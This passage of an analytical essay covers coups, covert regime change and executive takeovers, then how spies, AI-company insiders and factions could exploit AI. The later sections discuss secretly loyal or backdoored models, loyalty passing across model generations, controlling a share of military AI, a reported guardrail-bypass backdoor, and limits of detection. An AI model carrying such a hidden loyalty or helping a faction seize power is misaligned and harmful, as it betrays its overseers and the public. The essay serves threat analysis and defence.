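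The murder investigation went to Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the Defense Security Command, the agency that looked for disloyalty in the army. Chun also led Hanahoe, a secret society of officers who had mostly trained together at the military academy and helped one another into good posts. On 12 December, his men arrested General Jeong, supposedly over the murder, without the acting president's prior approval. Chun's friend and fellow Hanahoe member Roh Tae-woo brought troops to Seoul from the border with North Korea. Chun's agency listened to the phone calls of the commanders trying to stop him.

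The next day, the American ambassador, William Gleysteen, cabled Washington that South Korea had been through "a coup in all but name". The acting president stayed in office and the constitution remained in force. Chun took the presidency the following September.

The government already knew about Hanahoe. In 1973, the general who then ran military security had investigated the society, but Park had been promoting its members himself and protected most of them. Six years later, the authorities needed to reconsider a group that a previous president had decided to trust, while its leader controlled the agency that would normally have investigated it.

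Chun was already somewhat known by December. He had presented the results of the murder investigation on television, and Jeong reportedly intended to move him to a less important post, which may have prompted Chun to act. Outsiders knew about Chun and his office but much less about his network, which gave a two-star general the means to arrest his superior.

### The Soviet Union, 1991

Some of the most powerful people in the Soviet Union tried to seize power in August 1991 and failed. KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov organised the attempt with the defence minister, the interior minister, the prime minister and the vice-president. They cut off the telephones at President Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea on 18 August and announced the next morning that he was too ill to govern.

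Others had seen this coming. In June, the mayor of Moscow, Gavriil Popov, told the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, that a coup was under way and wrote down the names of several plotters, including Kryuchkov. Matlock wrote in his memoirs that he passed a warning to Gorbachev, who did not take it seriously. The CIA had been warning since the spring that hardliners were preparing to use force. Gorbachev himself had appointed Kryuchkov, and he relied on the KGB for much of his information.

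The plotters had the secret police, the army and surprise on their side, yet they gave up within three days. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, won the struggle over expectations because his side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the Russian parliament. They had also failed to arrest Yeltsin before they began.

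Kryuchkov's high office and control of an intelligence agency did not guarantee success, although people in such positions usually do well in Singh's data. Ranking him near the top of the threat list would have been correct but useless, because the person with the power to dismiss him did not act on the warning.

Of the four, only Gaddafi's group was obscure in the ordinary sense. Pinochet concealed his motive or formed it late, Chun had a covert network behind a known office, and Kryuchkov held a famous office in a secretive organisation. Counting all four as successes or failures for "hidden actors" would mix different things.

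### Covert American operations

Foreign intelligence agencies rarely appear in coup datasets, because these focus on plotters inside the state. Using declassified records, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke reported in 2016 that the United States made 66 covert attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, compared with six open ones. Of the covert attempts, 26 (39%) brought an American-backed government to power. Her 2018 book, *Covert Regime Change*, revised the number of covert attempts to 64, with about the same success rate.

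Her 2016 figures differ greatly by method.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting armed dissidents | 36 | 5 | 14% |
| Sponsoring coups | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Influencing elections | 16 | 12 | 75% |

These numbers are large for a single country, and they show that a foreign intelligence service can be an important actor in a seizure of power even when a local general ends up in charge. They also suggest that the service does best when it helps people who already have a good chance. A party that wins with secret American money might have won without it, and a coup that the CIA chose to sponsor may have looked promising from the start. The success rates therefore don't measure how much the secret help added.

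O'Rourke's count covers only the US government, which has declassified many of its files. Nobody can make an equally complete list for the Soviet Union or China. Even the American list may leave out operations whose files are still secret.

### When the leader is already in office

The evidence for ranking visible leaders first is much stronger in democracies, where the person who ends democracy is now often its elected leader. Political scientists call this an executive takeover or self-coup. A president or prime minister fills the courts with loyal judges, changes the election rules and weakens the press until the opposition has no realistic way to win.

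Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in 2016 that coups caused 64% of democratic collapses between 1946 and 1999. Between 2000 and 2010, elected leaders who gradually took more power caused 40%, the same share as coups. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, who counted declines in democracy as well as complete collapses, found in 2019 that such leaders caused roughly 70% of these episodes since the mid-1990s. The declines often end democracy altogether. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, reported that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024. Of the 27 that had started as democracies, only nine were still democracies.

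Davidson also says in the interview with Filan that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have looked much less secure against their own executives, and he gives Venezuela and Hungary as examples. These cases are probably a better guide than Libya in 1969 to who might seize power in a rich democracy. Among such countries, the base rate favours heads of government by a wide margin, because obscure officers have hardly ever taken one over.

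The figures are biased toward visible actors, because elected incumbents are always visible and a study of them can overlook the people behind them. President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992 with the army's support. Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army captain who effectively ran the intelligence service, then helped keep him in power by bribing judges, legislators and the owners of television stations. Few Peruvians knew the extent of the bribery until a video of one bribe became public in 2000. A dataset would accurately record one self-coup by one president, but it would omit Montesinos's role.

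Venezuela also complicates the comparison, because Hugo Chávez got his start in a covert faction but gained much more power as an elected president. He began organising a secret group of junior officers in the early 1980s. They attempted a coup in 1992, when he was a lieutenant colonel, but it failed. He became famous by admitting defeat on television, went to prison, and won the presidency in 1998.

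For a long time, researchers paid less attention to takeovers by incumbents than to coups. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that studies both, says that coups dominated academic work because of "their frequency and visibility". Tanks outside a palace are easier to notice than a change to the rules for appointing judges. Availability bias might lead analysts to overrate famous people, but it may also have led them to underrate the slow methods that famous people use.

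### The plots that nobody recorded

Successful coups are hard to hide because the country has a new leader, and failed ones usually leave arrests or gunfire behind. A plot that its members abandoned may leave no evidence. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, the largest global register, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. If those counts were complete, plotters would act on their plans about three times as often as they give up or get caught beforehand, which is hard to believe.

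In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) checked how much such registers miss. They searched for coups and plots from 1949 to 1968 in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia without looking at the existing datasets first. They read Arabic newspapers, memoirs, regional histories and declassified British and American files, whereas earlier researchers had relied mainly on Western news.

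| Country | Successful coups | Failed coups | Plots found | Plots in the Cline Center data | Plots in the Center for Systemic Peace data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 12 | 6 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Jordan | 0 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 40 | 6 | 6 |

The earlier datasets included the successful coups but missed most of the plots. In Syria, four plots from 1950 alone were in none of them. Jordan and Saudi Arabia had a reputation for avoiding coups, and an analyst who relied on the two registers of plots would have thought that almost nobody there was even trying to stage one. The datasets agree partly because each new team starts from its predecessors' lists and repeats their omissions.

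Thirteen of the 22 coups that went ahead succeeded, or 59%, but the rate falls to 21% if the 40 plots are counted as well. Some of the 40 may never have existed, since governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse for a purge. Other plots must be missing from the count because they left no trace even in memoirs and secret files. Three countries over 20 years are also too small a sample to correct the figures for the whole world.

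The missing plots could change the comparison between leaders and hidden actors in either direction. If junior officers' plots usually collapse before anyone acts, their true success rate is lower than 29%, but far more of them are plotting than the data show. If generals quietly abandon their plans and keep their jobs, their true success rate is also lower than the recorded 76.4%. To find out, researchers would have to record the position of everyone involved in the abandoned plots, including people with good reason to keep them secret.

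Plotters' own accounts may not reveal when a plot began. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls people who told him convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He later learned that some had begun plotting, or at least considering a coup, years earlier. The reason they gave may therefore have been a later justification for an older intention.

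Even the coups that went ahead are not a fair sample of what each group could do. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk, so the success rate tells us more about the risks they accept than about the governments they attack. A simple version of this idea uses G for what a plotter gains by winning and L for what he loses by failing. He should act once his chance of success, p, satisfies

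pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a general in a comfortable position would lose three times as much by failing as he would gain by winning. He should wait until he has a 75% chance of success. A captain who would lose only 0.4 times as much as he would gain should act at about 29%. These invented values nearly reproduce the success rates that Albrecht and colleagues found, without assuming that generals are any better at coups. Singh gives good reasons to think they are better, but we can't tell from the success rates alone how much of the gap comes from ability and how much from caution. An insider who waited for a general's odds might succeed much more often than the average captain has.

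The four cases above have a worse selection problem, because they are famous partly for being surprising. Thousands of captains in 1969 disliked their governments, and almost none of them seized power as Gaddafi did. To estimate how dangerous such people are, an analyst would need to know how many there were, how many considered a coup and how many tried. The cases prove that people few were watching can seize power, and they show how observers missed them, but nobody can use them to estimate how often this happens.

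Datasets also miss any seizure of power that leaves the leader in place. Albrecht and colleagues count only "overt attempts" to replace whoever holds executive power, and the other main datasets have similar rules. If a few intelligence officers controlled a president through blackmail, or by deciding what information reached him, there would be no overt attempt to replace him, and the datasets would record no coup.

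## What intelligence agencies, insiders and covert factions could do with AI

In 1979, Chun Doo-hwan could arrest his superior because his agency listened to the other commanders' phone calls and a friend had troops to bring to Seoul. Advanced AI could do some of the listening, and perhaps eventually some of the fighting, for people who command neither an agency nor a division. How much it would help hidden actors depends on what they already have. An intelligence agency has hackers and a secret budget but doesn't build the best AI models, while an engineer at an AI company works on those models but has authority over few people.

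### Intelligence agencies at home

A domestic intelligence agency can follow people, read their messages and keep files on politicians, often both legally and secretly. It usually has few troops, and its director can't give orders to judges or generals. A shortage of staff has also limited how much it can learn. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, describes how security services have struggled to find the few signs of spying in a mass of innocent recordings. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, expects AI to automate much of this work by recognising faces, processing intercepted audio and detecting when one person may have passed something to another in the street. He is writing about catching spies, but an agency could use the same tools to find out which generals meet opposition politicians, or to find secrets it could use to blackmail a president.

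This kind of surveillance works best against people who are already under suspicion. Mulligan gives the example of a spy who hides a memory card in a paper cup and drops it like litter. A security service can't investigate every cup dropped in a city, but it can investigate every cup dropped by a known intelligence officer. He concludes that a good cover will matter more than ever. By the same reasoning, AI surveillance would make it harder for a famous general to meet his conspirators, but it would do much less against a major whom nobody has a reason to follow. Plotters who work for the agency that runs the cameras may also be able to choose whom the system follows.

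Large numbers of military personnel already use frontier models, including on classified networks and for targeting in operations. Outsiders know much less about what intelligence agencies do with them. But an agency that buys a model has only a customer's access. Discussing heads of state in his interview with Filan, Davidson pointed out that an AI company has exclusive access to its newest systems by default, while a government would have to intervene heavily in their development to get the same access. An agency acting without the president's knowledge would find this even harder, because it would have to steal the model or persuade the company to hand it over secretly.

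The law restrains agencies too, at least in democracies. In the United States, a 1947 law denies the CIA police powers and bars it from internal security work. The president has to keep Congress's intelligence committees informed, although he can limit the most sensitive reports on covert action to eight members. A special court approves some kinds of surveillance.

Oversight of this kind doesn't make an agency visible to outsiders, though. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir," then "Not wittingly." Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and already knew that the agency was collecting phone records, but he couldn't reveal it. The public learned about it three months later from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had copied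 the agency's files. Until then, an analyst without a security clearance would have had no good way to score the agency's means, even though a court and some legislators knew about the programme.

### Intelligence agencies abroad

A foreign intelligence service doesn't answer to the legislature or courts of the country it spies on, and its own government may give it years to work. But it has no authority in the target country and few open supporters there. To put its candidate in power, it generally needs local partners, as the CIA did when it sponsored coups during the Cold War.

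AI companies give foreign intelligence services a new set of people to recruit. Mulligan wants every American case officer, the person who recruits and handles spies, to learn enough about AI to recognise valuable information, including how well frontier models perform and how well companies secure them. He also thinks AI developers may have unusual motives for spying, since many are uneasy about their own work. Some might respond to the traditional appeal to help the West beat China, but others think rivalry between countries is trivial compared with the danger AI poses to humanity. Mulligan suggests telling the latter group that only the United States can make sure AI is developed with care.

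Another country's intelligence officers could adapt that appeal to their own government. An engineer might then hand over secrets because he wants AI to be safe, and end up helping an agency whose aims he would hate. Someone looking for greed or ambition among the staff wouldn't notice him.

AI can help with recruiting. In some settings, models already persuade people at least as well as skilled humans. Mulligan imagines a case officer giving a model a target's social media posts and the agency's own files, and getting advice on what to say, which objections to expect and what to wear. He presents this as what agencies should do and makes few claims about what they are doing now.

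The evidence about hacking is better. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The group didn't need an insider or its own frontier model because it could rent access to Anthropic's. But this also let Anthropic see what the group was doing and shut down its accounts. Anthropic could have done neither if an intelligence service had stolen the model and run it on its own computers.

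AI also makes some parts of an agency's work harder. The surveillance that strengthens a security service at home endangers foreign spies in its territory. Informants can use AI to invent convincing stories, with matching documents and photographs, so a fabricator like Curveball might now need much less talent. Technical spying is also becoming cheap enough for others to do. Mulligan notes that anyone can now buy commercial satellite images that show objects about 30 centimetres across, which only spacefaring governments could once obtain. If other forms of spying become as widely available, agencies will lose some of the hidden advantage that rankings supposedly miss.

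### Engineers and researchers

Some technical staff are authorised to access a model while the company is still training it. An intelligence agency would have to steal that access or recruit someone to get it. Davidson thought the best-placed insiders were the people who handle the last stages of training, and he gave Filan the example of the OpenAI team that makes sure a model follows the company's written specification for its behaviour. He recommended that companies keep this work separate from testing for hidden goals, so that the people training a model can't undermine the tests.

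A job title is a poor guide to this kind of access. Two engineers with the same title might have very different access if one maintains the company's website and the other approves the final version of its model. A ranking with one row for "insiders" groups them together.

Engineers can't decide who uses their company's model. Filan pointed out that anyone planning a coup with a company's AI would want it to spread through the armed forces faster than rival systems, and Davidson agreed. If a competitor's AI ran half of the army, the plotters couldn't be confident of winning. A chief executive can try to speed up adoption by lobbying generals or cutting the price, while an engineer has to rely on the sales department.

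An engineer would also have trouble verifying the model's loyalty. Filan argued that a company that had built an AI able to hide its loyalty should worry that the AI was hiding goals of its own, in which case a coup might put the AI in power instead of the plotters. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company's own tests might provide strong evidence that the model had no such goals. A few engineers hiding their work from colleagues would have less time and computing power for those tests, so Filan's objection seems more serious for them.

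An engineer could instead copy a model and take it elsewhere. A stolen frontier model isn't much use to someone with only a laptop, because running it at scale takes a lot of specialised hardware. A foreign intelligence service could supply the hardware, along with hackers, money and somewhere to flee to. This is probably why Davidson and colleagues thought a few foreign insiders backed by a state could accomplish so much.

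### Factions that control what others depend on

Filan suggested an admiral might make his robot soldiers loyal to himself instead of the president. Davidson thought the people who buy such systems and set up their software would have a better chance than commanders who direct operations. If he is right, a list of dangerous officers should include some who work mostly on contracts and software, but most published lists stop at generals.

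The more an institution relies on AI, the more hidden actors could do. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. The contracts cover intelligence analysis, logistics, cybersecurity and strategic planning. A faction that controlled such systems might send fuel to the wrong base, delay a warning or change a president's intelligence summary. It wouldn't need the support of the officers who received the false information, as long as they kept trusting the system until it was too late to intervene.

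Controlling a minority of an automated army could be enough to seize power, as Davidson thought it could be with human soldiers. He told Filan that plotters might need to control only 10% of the military's AI systems, provided that the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Instructing military AI to stay out of politics could therefore help plotters, even though it sounds cautious. If the 90% defended the lawful government instead, the plotters would probably lose.

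Davidson also suggested a safeguard: putting two companies' AI systems in each robot so that one can shut the other down. If a faction had a hypothetical 5% chance of compromising each system, and the chances were independent, it would have a 0.25% chance of compromising both. But the chances could easily not be independent, since a faction in the office that installs both systems might reach the second as easily as the first. The safeguard works much better against an engineer who works for only one of the companies.

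Taking power also requires less cooperation than keeping it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. A faction that controlled the army's logistics for a day might capture the presidential palace, but it would still need people to collect taxes and run hospitals and power plants. A small, unpopular group couldn't ignore those people until AI could replace many of them. A president who seizes power already has a civil service working for him.

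### One loyal system in many offices

A compromised AI model could give a hidden group influence in places where the group has no members. The model's loyalty would have to be secret, because, as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with an open one. For example, if a company announced that its model would always take the founder's side, a defence ministry could buy a different model.

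A faction that compromises one AI model could gain help in thousands of offices, whereas a human spy usually works in one. Suppose a faction wants help inside the army, the police, the central bank, the main broadcaster and the president's office. If it has a 20% chance of placing a loyal person in each, and the chances are independent, its chance of succeeding in all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five instead use the same AI model, and the faction has a 2% chance of compromising it, its chance of having help in all five is also 2%, more than 60 times higher. These figures are made up, and the advantage shrinks quickly if the institutions use different models.

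How much the faction could do with that help depends on the kind of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between a basic backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, and a sophisticated secret loyalty, which makes a model work for someone in many situations without a trigger. A backdoor might put a security flaw into a ministry's software, but it wouldn't help the faction decide which minister to blackmail or when to act. A model with a sophisticated loyalty might make those decisions by itself.

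The greatest danger comes when AI systems build other AI systems. Companies increasingly use their models to write the code and run the experiments for the next generation. A secretly loyal model doing that work could pass its loyalty to its successor, which could do the same. The person it served would need access only once, and could still have a loyal model there years after resigning from the company or losing a security clearance. This matters more to an engineer or a spy than to a chief executive, who can expect to keep his access as long as he keeps his job.

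Even so, the loyalty would have to survive each round of development. If it had a 90% chance of passing from one generation to the next, it would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting through five. If checks by people and independently built systems cut the chance per generation to 50%, the chance of lasting through five would fall to about 3%. Nobody knows the real rate, but moderately good checks could make a large difference if companies repeat them for every model.

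The evidence that anyone can do this is still limited. Researchers have trained simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and audits have missed some of these test models. Banerjee and Aarne considered basic backdoors technically feasible but wrote early in 2026 that models still lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation that a sophisticated loyalty would need. They expected this to change in the near future, and models have improved a great deal since. They also describe a real backdoor from 2025 that let users bypass the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got it into the model working alone, from outside the company, so some kinds of tampering don't need an executive or a state.

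The best-known example of a deployed model favouring one person was probably an accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify xAI as its developer. If that is true, it wasn't a secret loyalty in the sense used here, because nobody created it deliberately. It does show that a company can release a model that defers to one person without telling users, although consulting someone's political opinions is very different from helping him seize power.

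The position paper argues that defenders have a better starting point against secret loyalties than against goals that an AI system develops by accident, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. That helps much less when the testers have never heard of the principal.

### Insiders and spies at technology companies

Several recent court cases give some idea of what insiders can reach. On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, plugged in and hidden in toilet paper, behind the television in an executive conference room regularly used to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July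 2025 and was not authorised to enter the room. Investigators allege that he used a work tool to ask where the company's leaders had their offices, and that someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a continuous recorder.

Prosecutors also cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), and alleged that a Saudi military official had bought tickets for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country. His lawyers replied that the official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

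On 24 November, a judge ruled that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports that, according to the defence, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that the defence was assuming, without support, that the investigation was over.

If the allegations are true, an engineer with no access to the executives' meetings came close to recording them. He might have learned which model the company would release next or what its leaders had promised a government, but he couldn't have used the recorder to change a model. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Prosecutors haven't accused him of seeking power for himself or anyone else, or charged him with spying for Saudi Arabia.

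Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had much better access. The US Justice Department announced in March 2024 that he had copied AI trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he seemed to be at work when he was in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files could have helped a competitor build computer systems for training AI, but they gave Ding no control over any of Google's models. His aims also seem to have been largely commercial, since he had founded his own AI company in China.

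Other alleged thefts involve no foreign state. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files about Grok before he joined OpenAI. Companies compete for people who know how a rival's model works, so an engineer who copies files may just want a better job.

An older case, at Twitter rather than an AI company, had more to do with politics. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the Justice Department accused two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of giving Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Someone in a similar job at an AI company might be able to read what dissidents have confided to a chatbot, which could be far more revealing than their Twitter accounts. But the case doesn't show insiders helping anyone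 seize power, since the Saudi government already had it and wanted information about its opponents.

None of these cases shows that anyone wanted to seize power, so they give a threat ranking almost no evidence of how many insiders want to. Theft and spying are much more often motivated by money, career ambition or loyalty to a home country. The cases are decent evidence of insiders' opportunities, because they show that hiring checks and office security don't keep out everyone who will misuse their access. But they include only people who drew suspicion, so they can't show how far a more careful insider would get.

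### The same tools in an executive's hands

Almost everything an engineer might do with a secretly loyal model would be easier for a chief executive, who can also sell the finished model to the army. The executive has access, authority and cover, while each hidden actor usually lacks at least one of these. For example, an intelligence agency has excellent cover but has to get access from a company, and a training engineer has access but little authority.

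One reason for doubt is that other companies have had dangerous products without using them to take over. Filan asked whether any weapons manufacturer had ever staged a coup, and Davidson didn't know of one. The nearest example they discussed was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary company, who marched his men towards Moscow in 2023 and then gave up. Davidson thought arms companies had stayed out of politics partly because trained soldiers have to operate their weapons and partly because armies buy from many suppliers. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and one or two AI companies might come to supply most of the software, both of which would make a takeover easier for whoever runs those companies.

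Filan also objected that the heads of AI companies already have very comfortable lives, so even a 5% chance that a secretly loyal AI had goals of its own might put them off. Davidson answered that a company that had decided to release a powerful model must already have accepted some of this risk, and that training the model to be loyal to its chief executive might not add much to it. He agreed that an executive who took the danger seriously would hesitate to push the model into the armed forces. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends largely on how worried the particular executive is, which an outsider can judge only from what he says and does.

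The Grok episode points to an advantage that only prominent people have. If xAI's explanation is right, the model looked up Musk's opinions because it could identify its maker, though nobody had instructed it to. A model might defer to a famous founder by accident, but an engineer whose name hardly appears in its training data would have to create that loyalty deliberately.

Executives can also use the methods of hidden actors. Suppose a chief executive asks three trusted engineers to make the company's next model loyal to him and tells nobody else. He then leads a covert faction, even though he is one of the most visible people in the industry. An analyst who relied on his public appearances could rank him first and still not know that the faction existed.

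## What gives secret plans away

An analyst who can't see a covert faction can still look for the things it would need. Seizing and holding a country takes people, money, computing power and public authority. People talk, purchases and power lines leave records, and public authority has to be exercised openly. If these traces are hard enough to hide, an actor who leaves none probably can't seize power, and analysts are right to rank visible actors first. This argument is strong partly because it doesn't depend on knowing who wants to rule.

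### How well people keep secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long hoaxes such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. His model gives everyone who knows the secret the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and assumes that one leak is enough. If N people know throughout, the chance that the secret comes out within t years is

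L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Here (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that nobody leaks in a year, so the square brackets contain the chance that somebody does. The exponential function, exp, turns that yearly rate into a total over t years.

Grimes estimated the leak rate per person from three scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each became public. For PRISM, which he treated as secret for six years, he assumed all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew and got 4.09 leaks per million people per year. The FBI case gave 245 per million. He used the lower rate in his main results, to err on the side of conspiracies staying secret.

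The table applies both rates to plots that last ten years.

| People who know | Chance of exposure at 4.09 per million | Chance of exposure at 245 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 18.3% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.41% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.2% |

The original paper contained a mistake, but it doesn't affect these figures. For groups that shrink as members die, its formula allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. Readers criticized the equations within days in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and Grimes published a new version in *Correction* (2016) that adds up the risk over time. Both versions give the same answer when the size of the group stays constant. Grimes still used the lower leak rate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

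The main weakness is that Grimes estimated the leak rate only from conspiracies that had leaked, as Hagen points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Suppose ten agencies of 30,000 people each hold a secret for six years, and only one has a leak. Counting all ten gives one leak in 1.8 million person-years, or about 0.6 per million. Someone who had heard only about the leak would apply Grimes's method to that agency alone and get 4.09 per million, about seven times too high.

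Grimes admitted that this bias was possible but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. The most important was that everyone in an agency knew its secret. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the leak rate would be 100 times higher, and a group of 100 would have a 33% chance of exposure over ten years instead of 0.41%. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, because nobody can count the conspiracies that are still secret.

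Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study from 1947, when doctors began to withhold an effective treatment, although they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers that estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 per million, which would reduce the 18.3% in the table to about 12%.

A leak doesn't always expose a secret, either. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, revealed that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it, Congress took an interest, and little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents seven years later. An engineer who told a reporter about a faction at her company but had no proof might do no better. Plotters who can act within a year also don't need to keep their secret for ten. At the lower rate, even a group of 5,000 would have only a 2% chance of exposure in that time.

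The percentages are therefore unreliable, but Hagen accepts that, all else being equal, a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed. That counts against any hidden actor who needs thousands of helpers, but hardly against five engineers if five are enough to do the job.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a useful test because it was large and historians know who found out. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and lasted about three years. If all of them had known the secret, Grimes's formula would give a 71% chance of exposure at the lower rate. But most workers at the uranium and plutonium plants didn't know what they were making. If 5,000 people (an invented figure) understood the purpose, the chance would fall to 6%.

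The project's managers worked hard to keep that number down. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, they separated the working groups, housed scientists and their families in government accommodation, and monitored communication with the outside world, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Officials told a few congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed help with the budget, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, agreed to stop asking about the project. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, after he became president. The public found out in August, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

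In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the work must have become secret. The missing papers were good evidence because he had good reason to expect them. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass later passed information from Los Alamos to Soviet intelligence. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb project.

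The project stayed hidden from voters and legislators but not from a foreign intelligence service that was looking for it. Of the spies inside it, Fuchs confessed in 1950, and the public didn't learn about Hall until the mid-1990s. A few people inside a huge secret project kept their own secret for decades after the project had lost its own, roughly as Grimes's model predicts.

The managers also had advantages that few plotters share. They worked for an elected government during a popular war, and newspapers cooperated with the censors. A state protected Biopreparat too. Neither case shows that a company or a faction could keep a coup secret while thousands of people knew they were preparing it.

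### Buildings, electricity and chips

The data centre needed to train a frontier model can give away a secret plan even if everyone involved keeps quiet. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch estimates the sites' computing capacity from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and pictures of cooling equipment. When xAI put the turbines for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis across the state border in Mississippi, Epoch found them there. Competitors flew a plane over an xAI data centre in Memphis to study how the company had built and powered it, Gardizy reports in *Why Elon Musk's AI Rivals Will Face Delays with Supercomputers*.

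Small sites are much harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what would give away sites of different sizes, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The power figure for the largest site in the table comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

| H100 chips or equivalent | Approximate power | What an observer outside might see |
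|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A huge power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an oddly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In a test on sites that nobody was trying to hide, one program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators couldn't rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone were deliberately hiding them.

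Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the remaining 4.5 million also have traceable owners, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A secret project would also find it hard to explain its chip purchases to a bank. At about $30,000 each, a typical price when the H100 was new, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, far too much for a few officers to hide as expenses.

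Electricity use can reveal sites that satellites miss. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts, the same as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power at night, so a load that stays flat around the clock stands out. Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. At the peak in British Columbia, about 4,000 cannabis growers were stealing electricity, each probably using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

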